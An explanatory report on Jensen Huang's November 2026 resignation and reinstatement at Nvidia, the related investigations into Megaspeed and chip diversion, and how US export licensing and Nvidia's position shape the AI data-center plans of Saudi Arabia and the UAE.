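# The November 2026 Nvidia leadership crisis and Gulf AI investments

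## Why Gulf AI plans depend on Nvidia chips and US export licences

Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the US chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of being a Chinese asset. Nvidia is the dominant maker of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have tied national plans to buying them. Within a week the business press was asking whether those plans were in danger. Hancock (2026) wrote in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that Gulf countries would be vulnerable to any dramatic change in Nvidia's strategy, but that their governments were more immediately worried that Washington would become slower to approve chip exports. Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to bring Huang back, as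 Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. The Gulf relied on Nvidia and on US permission to receive its products before the scandal, and it still does.

### Chips, racks, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which the company first designed to draw the images in video games, carry out thousands of these calculations at once, so they suit this work much better than the general-purpose processor in a laptop.

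A leading model needs far more than one chip. Engineers mount chips on trays and slide the trays into a rack, a cabinet roughly the height of a person that also holds the power supply, cooling pipes and cabling. Nvidia now treats the rack as the product. Its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs, and Nvidia designed it as a single system of seven chips and five rack trays instead of assembling it from standard parts (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*). A cluster is many racks connected by a fast network and working on the same job. The data center is the building that houses the cluster, with its grid connection, cooling plant and guards.

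Electricity limits how many racks a building can hold, so companies usually state a data center's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) rather than number of chips. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

### What the Gulf states want from them

Two companies are carrying out most of the Gulf's AI plans. G42 is an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates. It is developing Stargate UAE, a 1 GW computing cluster, with Nvidia and other US partners. Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain builds data centers and sells their computing power.

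The most obvious motive for the Gulf's AI plans is non-oil income. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, a policy note from November 2024, described AI as central to both countries' development strategies, and Nvidia presented its work with Humain as serving Vision 2030, the Saudi program for diversifying the economy. A data center lets an energy exporter turn electricity into a service it can sell abroad over data cables. Under Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia, from October 2026, 50 MW of the planned 84 MW would serve an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

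Both states also have resources that data center developers elsewhere struggle to get: their own gas, strong sun for solar farms, state money, and empty land where a government can approve a very large site without years of local objections. In November 2026 the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million in two loans, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), published by the investment site Nexithon Technologies. The larger loan, up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines sized for 1 GW of future computing, and the smaller, up to $293 million, pays for GPUs for about 25 MW. Nexithon Technologies reads the gap between those capacities as a bet that grid connections will replace chips as the bottleneck, because the kingdom has too few connections that are ready on time. But state money is limited, and by September 2026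 Humain was looking for outside investors while the kingdom reined in its spending, Fortune (2026) reported.

The last motive is national control, which is the hardest to reconcile with reliance on imported chips. If a government rents all its computing from foreign data centers, its records and the AI systems its ministries rely on fall under another country's law. Humain has therefore offered locally hosted computing to government services, banks, energy companies and hospitals, according to Middle East AI News. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, saw the same aim in Humain's investment fund, which offers start-ups money if they bring computing or talent to the kingdom. He called it "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". Saudi Arabia can control servers once they are in the country, but it still depends on Nvidia to supply chips for new ones and on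 the US government to license their export.

### Why buyers find Nvidia hard to replace

In the three months to 25 October 2026 Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and 93% of it, $107.6 billion, came from data centers. These figures are in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), along with a less famous one that says more about the company's position: a gross margin of 74.8%. Out of every dollar that customers paid, about 25 cents covered the cost of the goods. Buyers who pay four times the cost of a product, and double their purchases while doing so, do not seem to think that they have an equal substitute. (Some of that margin may reflect a general shortage of AI chips, from which any supplier would profit.)

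Performance partly explains the dependence on Nvidia. In August 2026 Nvidia said that a Vera Rubin system had produced 3,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that this was four times the speed of the nearest alternative. But Nvidia chose the comparison, which covers one mid-sized model on one type of task with very long inputs. It tests inference and does not show how the rivals compare in training.

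The network matters at least as much once a job spreads over thousands of chips. During training, GPUs must constantly exchange partial results, and a GPU waiting for data uses power without doing useful work. Nvidia sells the NVLink connections that let the GPUs in a rack work almost as one processor, and InfiniBand, a type of network that joins the racks. A customer who replaces the GPUs must also replace much of this networking equipment, and a cluster that mixes two makers' chips is awkward to run as a single machine.

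Gulf AI plans also depend on Nvidia because of CUDA, the platform of programming tools and ready-made routines that it released in 2007. Code written for CUDA runs only on Nvidia's GPUs unless it is translated. This barrier is easy to overstate, since most AI developers work in higher-level tools such as PyTorch, which also run on chips from Nvidia's chief rival AMD, and Google trains its leading models on chips of its own design. The finely tuned code underneath is harder to move, as are the habits of the engineers who wrote it. Google can pay people to redo that work for its own models. Humain and G42 are in a weaker position because they want to rent computing power to other companies, so they have to offer machines that already run their customers' software.

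Humain has also been buying alternatives to Nvidia's chips. By November 2025 it had a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 MW of computing over five years, an agreement with Qualcomm for 200 MW starting in 2026, and a partnership with the start-up Groq, as Fortune (2025) reported. It has since taken delivery of Qualcomm hardware, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. These deals give Humain some protection against trouble at Nvidia, such as a new chief executive with less interest in the Gulf. The Groq partnership gives less protection than it once did, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin system included a Groq component in the August speed test. The deals give almost no protection against a change in US export policy, because AMD, Qualcomm and Groq are also US companies and the US controls on AI chips apply regardless of brand.

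### How the US licensing system works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on exports of sensitive civilian technology. An export licence is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. A company that wants to ship racks of AI chips to Riyadh has to settle several matters first.

It begins with the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each kind of controlled product, and advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them have codes of their own. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which combines the chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

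TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI300X performs about 2,615 trillion, which gives about 20,900. Both chips are far over the threshold. A buyer could stay below it with much slower chips, but would need many more of them, and more power and cabling, to do the same work.

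A factory in Taiwan makes most of these chips, but US export rules can still apply to them. BIS claims authority over many foreign-made products whose design or manufacture relies on US technology, and nearly all advanced chips rely on it. Gulf states could buy from Chinese suppliers instead, and the Washington Institute's note warned that too protective a US policy could push them to do so. But in May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could itself break US export rules, so a Gulf company that built on Huawei would be putting its access to Nvidia at risk.

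Whether an export needs a licence also depends on which group BIS has put the destination country in. Group A contains close partners of the United States. Group D contains countries that raise a particular concern, for instance over missile technology or an arms embargo, and Group E contains those under the heaviest restrictions, such as Cuba and Iran. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in Group D, despite being friendly to Washington, when BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to much of the group in that same October 2023 rule.

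Even when the destination country is acceptable, BIS looks at who will receive the chips and for what purpose. It publishes an Entity List of organizations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence, and it restricts sales for purposes such as weapons development in any country. It also considers ownership, so a Chinese company's subsidiary does not count as a Gulf buyer just because it has an office in Dubai. The underlying concern is diversion, the rerouting of exported chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them.

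If the shipment needs a licence, the exporter, usually the US seller, applies for it. BIS shares the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, any of which can object, and a dispute can go through a series of committees as far as the president. Officials may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions on quantity, security and reporting. BIS can also write a general rule that lets exporters sell to some buyers without individual applications, as it did for approved UAE organizations in July 2026. Congress can change the law under which BIS acts, but it does not issue licences, and one analyst told Hancock that this limited its direct power here.

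Nvidia's chief executive has no formal part in the licensing decision. Huang's troubles could still affect it, because officials rely on the exporter for much of what they know about a buyer, and they may trust Nvidia less after a suspected foreign intelligence operation against him.

### How many chips a gigawatt holds

Gulf governments announce their projects in gigawatts, while US officials have approved exports in numbers of chips. Comparing the two takes a conversion rate, and Humain's October 2026 plan supplies one, with about 27,000 GPUs for up to 84 MW:

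84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 GPUs ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per GPU

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 3.1 kilowatts ≈ 320,000 GPUs per gigawatt

The ratio of power to GPUs is useful only if the 84 MW and the 27,000 GPUs cover the same stages of the project, which they appear to do. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) relays a breakdown from The National in which the stages add up to both totals. The breakdown also shows how much the ratio depends on the chip generation.

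| Stage of Humain's plan | Power | GPUs | Kilowatts per GPU | GPUs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B300) | 14 MW | about 6,000 | 2.3 | about 430,000 |
| Vera Rubin | 70 MW | about 21,000 | 3.3 | about 300,000 |
| Whole plan | 84 MW | about 27,000 | 3.1 | about 320,000 |

It is also unclear whether the 84 MW is the power that reaches the computers or the power that the whole site draws, and cooling makes the difference considerable in a desert summer. If it covers only the computers, and cooling and other losses add 30%, each GPU needs about 4 kilowatts from the grid and a 1 GW connection supports only about 250,000 GPUs. But in May 2025 Humain and Nvidia spoke of several hundred thousand GPUs in 500 MW, which is less than 2 kilowatts each if "several" means at least three. The figure of 320,000 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

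It is also a count of chips, not a measure of computing power. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin holds about 30% fewer GPUs than a gigawatt of B300s. But Nvidia says its Vera Rubin rack produces roughly ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous Grace Blackwell rack (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Even if the true gain is half that, a project that waits a year for its licence and then receives newer chips may end up with more computing power than first planned.

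The Gulf's cheap electricity is a modest advantage compared with the price of the GPUs. A GPU that draws 3.1 kilowatts all year uses about 27,000 kilowatt-hours, so every cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour saves its owner about $270 a year. The Saudi loan of up to $293 million for 25 MW would buy about 8,000 GPUs, or roughly $36,000 for each, if it covers the full purchase. Having a gigawatt available soon is probably a much bigger advantage than a few cents off the electricity, because the supply of power limits how fast data centers can grow.

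At the same price, Humain's 27,000 GPUs would cost around $1 billion, less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in a single quarter. Newer chips will cost more, and the Gulf's long-term plans are far larger than this order, but for now the dependence is mostly on the Gulf's side.

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Grace Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain. That many chips would use 80 to 110 MW, about a tenth of Stargate UAE's capacity. Abu Dhabi plans a full campus of 5 GW around the cluster, enough for roughly 1.6 million GPUs.

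## Jensen Huang's resignation and return at Nvidia, November 2026

Huang had led Nvidia for all of its 33 years when he resigned, and in the last few he had become its chief salesman to foreign governments. Several governments started buying GPUs after he met a minister or head of state, whereas cloud companies buy them through their purchasing departments. His departure therefore mattered more abroad than the loss of most chief executives would.

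### Selling "sovereign AI"

Sovereign AI is Nvidia's name for a country's capacity to produce AI with its own data centers, data and workforce. Huang promoted it in person. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, he told officials that every country needed it because a nation's data holds its language, history and culture, and the nation should not leave others to turn that data into AI. In May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia, he announced Humain's first order of Nvidia chips at an investment forum in Riyadh. The following month he appeared with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany within a week.

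Nvidia has a good commercial reason to seek government customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could one day move more of their work to their own chips, but a ministry or state-owned company can rarely do that. In August 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the company expected more than $20 billion from sovereign AI that fiscal year, over twice as much as the year before and roughly a tenth of its revenue.

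Huang also argued for these sales in Washington. He publicly criticized US export controls and lobbied lawmakers himself. A photograph published with Asharq Al-Awsat's *Jensen Huang Built the Company That Powers AI* (2026) shows him on Capitol Hill in July 2026, on his way to a senator's office. A foreign buyer who dealt with Huang therefore got both a supplier and an advocate with access to the president.

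The chief executive's importance can be overstated, since the contracts are with Nvidia, whoever runs it, and the chips would have been just as good under Kress. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia has to decide which customers wait, and a buyer with the chief executive's personal attention probably waits less.

### From the first reports to the resignation

US newspapers began reporting on Huang's affair with the suspected Chinese asset in early November 2026. She was a businesswoman and former chief executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that bought Nvidia hardware. On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation, citing reports that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. The company said the same day that he was "committed to continuing to lead" it, according to ABC News' *NVIDIA announces investigation of CEO amid foreign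 intelligence target allegations* (2026). In NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and apologized to his family and employees.

On 9 November Trump said that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving Huang (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). The next day the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to carry out the investigation. Calls for Huang to leave increased, and on Thursday 12 November he resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect.

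Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation. Kress became interim chief executive and remained chief financial officer, a job she had held since 2013. Harvey C. Jones, a venture investor who had once run the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first board chair. The board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Jones said he expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

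Nvidia's shares fell when the market opened that day, by 14% according to the Associated Press and 12% according to NBC News. The company's market value dropped below $4 trillion at one point, but by midday the shares were down only about 4%. These figures are in Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

The board's investigation and Congress's interest both continued after Huang's resignation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in*, Huang had agreed by 13 November to appear before a House committee, and the Senate wanted him to appear on 3 December.

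### Eleven days without Huang

Much of the technology industry wanted Huang back. By 16 November, more than 158,000 people, including Elon Musk and Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick, had signed an open letter urging the board to reinstate him (Arab News, *Musk, tech leaders back Jensen Huang*, 2026). Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had never seen the tech world so unanimous about anything, and that the directors who disagreed were not in tech.

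On 17 November Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled, and Jones told analysts on the call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The shares fell sharply that week and pulled other AI stocks down with them. The results reflected orders that customers had placed while Huang was in charge, but investors were worried about future orders. Nolan reported that some of them feared Nvidia's investments in other AI companies would weaken or collapse without him.

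On Sunday 22 November, Trump called for Huang's reinstatement. The board voted the next day to restore him to all three of his positions. Kress returned to serving solely as chief financial officer, and Jones stayed on as chair. Nvidia's shares were up 29% just before trading opened and about 34% at midday. The S&P 500 also rose 5%.

Within two weeks, Nvidia's shares had more or less lost their 34% gain, which took a fall of about 25%. *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares fell by more than 5% on 7 December and had lost 17% over five days, returning them to their lows from before the reinstatement. Huang was chief executive throughout those two weeks, so it seems unlikely that investors were paying only for his management on 23 November. They may also have been betting that the White House's support would end Nvidia's legal and political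 trouble.

### Why the board changed its mind

Nvidia's board gave two reasons for its decision. It was satisfied with Huang's candor and ability to lead after several meetings with him, and it was confident, based on input from "senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk. Trump called the decision "correct and proper", said he had convinced the board to make it, and wrote that the government had no reason to believe Huang's return posed any risk.

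Critics objected that the board had reversed itself under political pressure while the investigations were still open. Huang's testimony in December gave them more evidence. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return. If the board based its security finding on what those officials said, it relied on an administration whose president was openly asking for that result.

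The board may have had reasons other than political pressure to reinstate Huang. Directors answer to shareholders, the share price had just collapsed, and the company's most prominent supporters were telling the board daily that it had made a huge mistake. The analyst Dan Ives thought the board "had no choice" but to bring Huang back. The share losses, the lobbying and the president's intervention all came within a few days of each other, and nobody outside the boardroom can say which decided the vote.

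The critics have a stronger case about the order of events. The board hired outside lawyers on 10 November to investigate, and declared itself satisfied 13 days later, before they had finished. If the lawyers find something Huang did not tell the directors, the board will have to judge him again after publicly vouching for him.

### The suspected intelligence link

Huang has acknowledged the affair and described it to Congress. The claim that the woman worked for Chinese intelligence remains an allegation. The New York Times published the most detailed version on 22 November, the day before the board voted. According to Tangermann's summary, the Times reported that she had extensive contact with China's top spy agency during the affair in 2025 and that US intelligence tracked those communications.

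CBS News reported on 6 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the FBI is investigating whether she broke US law on foreign agents. According to Inquisitr, the investigation concerns two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who act for foreign interests in the United States to register with the government. Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act in the country as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general. A conviction under either law would not by itself show that she obtained secrets from Huang, because neither requires prosecutors to prove that anyone stole a secret.

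Huang denies that he knew of any such link. "I did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset," he said at the Senate hearing, in a clip published with BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). He says he first learned of the suspicion from The New York Times. Reuters reported on 7 December that it could not reach the woman for comment (AsiaOne, 2026).

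These claims would have quite different implications for Nvidia. A foreign intelligence service can target an executive without the executive knowing it or giving anything away. Such targeting would not show that Huang had been disloyal, but it would still be a serious matter for a company whose products the US government controls, and it would justify tighter security around him.

### Huang's candor with Nvidia

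The evidence against Huang is stronger here because some of it comes from one of his own senior executives. In mid-November, Reuters reported that he had misled Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and its marketing chief about the affair, allegedly by describing the relationship as a business one. Teter testified to the House in early December that he had not known the woman was Huang's girlfriend, and he contradicted Huang on other key issues.

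Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, dealt with the US government over Megaspeed, a customer that his chief executive's girlfriend had run. In August 2025 he contacted the Commerce Department officials who were investigating the company, according to The New York Times' unnamed sources. If his testimony is accurate, he did so without knowing about a conflict of interest that any lawyer in his position would have wanted to know about.

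Huang, who holds a security clearance, also had to account for what he had told the government. He testified that his attorneys had advised him that he did not have to disclose the relationship on a form connected with the clearance. His explanation acknowledges the omission, and its strength depends on what he told the attorneys.

The board said on 23 November that it was satisfied with Huang's candor, more than a week before Teter testified. The directors may have already heard Teter's account in private. If not, they reached their conclusion without some of the most relevant evidence.

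### Nvidia's export compliance

The business side of the affair matters more to the Gulf than the personal side. Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024 because they suspected it of routing Nvidia chips to China. The case later moved to the Justice Department at Justice's request. Public Trust Tracker notes that much of this history comes from unnamed officials, but Reuters also reports that the two departments are still investigating whether Megaspeed and other companies broke export control law in their dealings with Nvidia.

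Megaspeed was a large customer. On 1 December Reuters reported that the company's internal records listed $13.3 billion in contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed did not respond to Reuters' questions. The Saudi loan to Humain implies a price of roughly $36,000 per GPU. At that price, $13.3 billion would buy about 370,000 GPUs, more than ten times the 35,000 chips authorized for G42 and Humain in November 2025. The comparison is crude, since the contracted hardware may not all have been delivered and the price per GPU depends on the equipment that comes with it. But a suspected leak of that size would give US officials a reason to re-examine every foreign company that rents out Nvidia's chips, including G42 and Humain.

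Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. In his prepared remarks, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*. He promised to "get to the bottom of" what had happened.

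The dispute is therefore about what Nvidia knew. Tangermann reports that lawmakers have asked why Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed after putting the company on its own no-sale list. If that sequence is right, Nvidia will find it difficult to claim ignorance, although a sale can break a company's internal policy without breaking the law. Nvidia has said it consults Commerce Department officials to answer questions and ask for guidance, and the department has said it acted "strictly by the book".

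Trump has said that there was no evidence of unlawful conduct. On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche said more narrowly that the Justice Department had so far found no evidence that Nvidia or Huang had committed crimes. "So far" is an important qualification because investigators had subpoenaed Nvidia for help only days before.

### New oversight inside Nvidia

While Huang was away, Nvidia's board began changing how the company handles exports, and it kept the changes when he returned. On 17 November it created the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, a permanent committee of three directors: Suzanne Nora Johnson, who chairs it, Stephen C. Neal and John O. Dabiri. The committee is to meet at least once a quarter and hire outside experts. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on day-to-day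 matters, so an employee worried about a shipment can reach the board without going through Huang.

The board added a search for a chief compliance officer on 23 November. Nvidia announced a wider plan (ABC News, *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance*, 2026) on 30 November, the day before Huang's first appearance in Congress. The plan included two more new posts, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security.

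The chief compliance officer's reporting line is less clear. The board said on 23 November that the officer would report to its Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, but Morales (2026) writes in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* that all three new executives will report to the chief executive. These could both be true if the officer has two reporting lines, as the compliance teams do. If only the later version is true, the person responsible for policing Nvidia's conduct will work for an executive whose own conduct is under investigation, which would considerably weaken the original plan.

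In the part of the plan most relevant to Gulf buyers, Nvidia will require new cloud providers outside the United States to use security tools and will carry out on-site checks after shipment, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026). One of these tools, Fleet Intelligence, already runs on more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about a third of the number that one gigawatt of data center capacity would support, so Nvidia would have to expand its use greatly to monitor most of its chips. As existing customers, G42 and Humain may be exempt from the requirement for new ones, but they would have little reason to refuse checks that reassure US officials.

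### The investigations in December 2026

At least five sets of inquiries were open in early December, and people often confuse them. Tangermann's headline, for example, describes a criminal investigation of Nvidia, but Reuters reported that the FBI was investigating the businesswoman and that Nvidia was not the focus of the export-control case. CBS News reported that these two federal investigations are separate.

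| Who is investigating | Subject | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's independent directors, with outside lawyers | The reported foreign intelligence effort against Huang | The board said on 23 November that the work would continue to its conclusion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator | Whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors | The Wall Street Journal reported a civil inquiry in November |
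| Commerce and Justice departments | Whether Megaspeed and other companies broke export law in dealings with Nvidia | Investigators subpoenaed Nvidia in the week of 30 November |
| FBI | Whether Megaspeed's former chief executive broke foreign-agent laws | CBS News reported the inquiry on 6 December |
| House and Senate committees | Chip smuggling, Nvidia's compliance and the Commerce Department's enforcement | Huang testified on 1 and 3 December, and senators may subpoena Nvidia's directors |

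Some US states are also asking about Nvidia's compliance, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*.

The House questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing formally about the oversight of export controls. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter and warned Huang that it would not fade from public consciousness.

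The SEC inquiry is probably the least important of these for Gulf buyers, because it could cost Nvidia money but does not bear on who may receive chips. The export-control investigation and the scrutiny of the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, both do. House and Senate Democrats are examining whether Nvidia had too much influence over the department's handling of Megaspeed, and the Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The officials who decide on licences for Riyadh and Abu Dhabi therefore face the charge that they were too easy on Nvidia, and quickly approving another large shipment would make that charge harder to rebut.

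## US chip licences for the Gulf, 2023 to 2025

Until 2023, a company in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could buy Nvidia's best chips on much the same terms as one in Paris. The US then began requiring licences for Gulf buyers, at first as a measure against China. By the end of 2025, how many chips a Gulf company's licence covered depended largely on what its government had agreed with the White House.

### The 2023 licence requirement

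The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, to keep them out of China's military and surveillance programs. Chinese buyers could still try to get the chips through another country, so a year later BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered countries in Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), except those that also belonged to certain groups of close US partners.

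The rule took effect on 17 November 2023. The law firm King & Spalding lists more than 40 affected places, including all six Gulf monarchies. The UAE was in Country Group D:4. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains that BIS was adding countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China.

Under the rule, BIS would presume approval for most applications outside Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of those places. Gulf buyers such as G42 therefore started with a presumption of approval, but it did not set a deadline for a decision. Microsoft and OpenAI waited months for licences to send chips to the UAE, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade-press summary of reporting by The Wall Street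 Journal and others.

The licence requirement gave US officials leverage. According to ServerNews, while G42 was preparing a deal with Microsoft, it reportedly agreed with the US government to end all its dealings with China in exchange for American AI technology. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The UAE Embassy's *AI/Tech* page dates the clearance of advanced chips under the Microsoft deal to 7 December 2024, more than a year after the licence requirement took effect.

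### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that would have replaced much of this bargaining with numerical limits. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave 18 close allies almost unrestricted access to AI chips. It capped the computing power that most other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, could import. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says that a three-year roadmap would give industry predictability and reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters.

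The basic ceiling was 50,000 GPUs per country, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. BIS set the limit in total processing performance (TPP), and 50,000 is the equivalent in chips like the H100, so a country buying newer chips would have reached it with far fewer. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 60,000.

50,000 H100s × 15,800 TPP ≈ 790 million TPP

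790 million TPP ÷ 60,000 TPP ≈ 13,000 GB300s

Saudi Arabia and the UAE would each have been limited to about 13,000 GB300s through 2027. A government could double that limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and a company could apply to become a validated end user, with its own allocation outside the national one. G42 was eligible to apply, but it would have had to satisfy BIS about its ownership, staff and supply chain, and meet the strict security standard that US agencies require of cloud services holding sensitive data. The Biden White House put such a company's allocation at up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years.

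Even the larger allocation would have been too small for Abu Dhabi's plans. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the full 1 GW cluster will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s and expects it in early 2028. The basic national ceiling would have covered 2.5% of that, and a company allocation about 16%. US cloud companies could have supplied some of the rest under a separate authorization, but the rule required them to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

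### The agreements of May 2025

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 12 May 2025, three days before its main requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

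Gulf buyers gained less from this than the headlines suggested, because the ceilings disappeared but the 2023 licence requirement stayed. Buyers also no longer had a published figure to plan around. The administration now decided how many chips a Gulf company could have, and Trump landed in Riyadh the next day to discuss it. Fortune (2025) reported that the same set of announcements included BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, so Washington was discouraging the main alternative just as it offered the Gulf more American chips.

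The UAE and the United States announced an AI Acceleration Partnership during the tour, with the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi as its first project. The UAE's ambassador in Washington wrote that it involved "dual investments" (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). According to a White House fact sheet, the UAE would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Taken literally, this commitment would require the UAE to build or finance at least 5 GW of data centers in the United States to match the Abu Dhabi campus.

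The UAE also promised to protect the chips through what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules for approved organizations. Al Otaiba said the rules included regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments (The National, 2025).

Saudi Arabia's main chip agreement that week was Humain's commercial deal with Nvidia. The Decoder reported that its first phase covered 18,000 GB300s. The deal did not authorize Nvidia to export the chips. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Humain had a Saudi regulator's permission to buy them, but its chief executive, Tareq Amin, was still waiting for the US government's permission. Humain was already building the data centers for the chips.

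### The licences of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the day Trump hosted Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman at an investment forum in Washington, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) confirms that this limit applied to each company separately. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explains that "equivalent" refers to computing power, so the companies could presumably buy other chips with the same total computing power.

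The total processing performance (TPP) of 35,000 GB300s is about 2.1 billion, 2.7 times the basic ceiling that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a whole country. A single company in each country now had that much, although G42 might have qualified for more under the rule as a validated end user.

Both licences required the companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department did not publish these requirements. It said that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were unsettled when the licences were announced. BIS was to monitor compliance afterwards.

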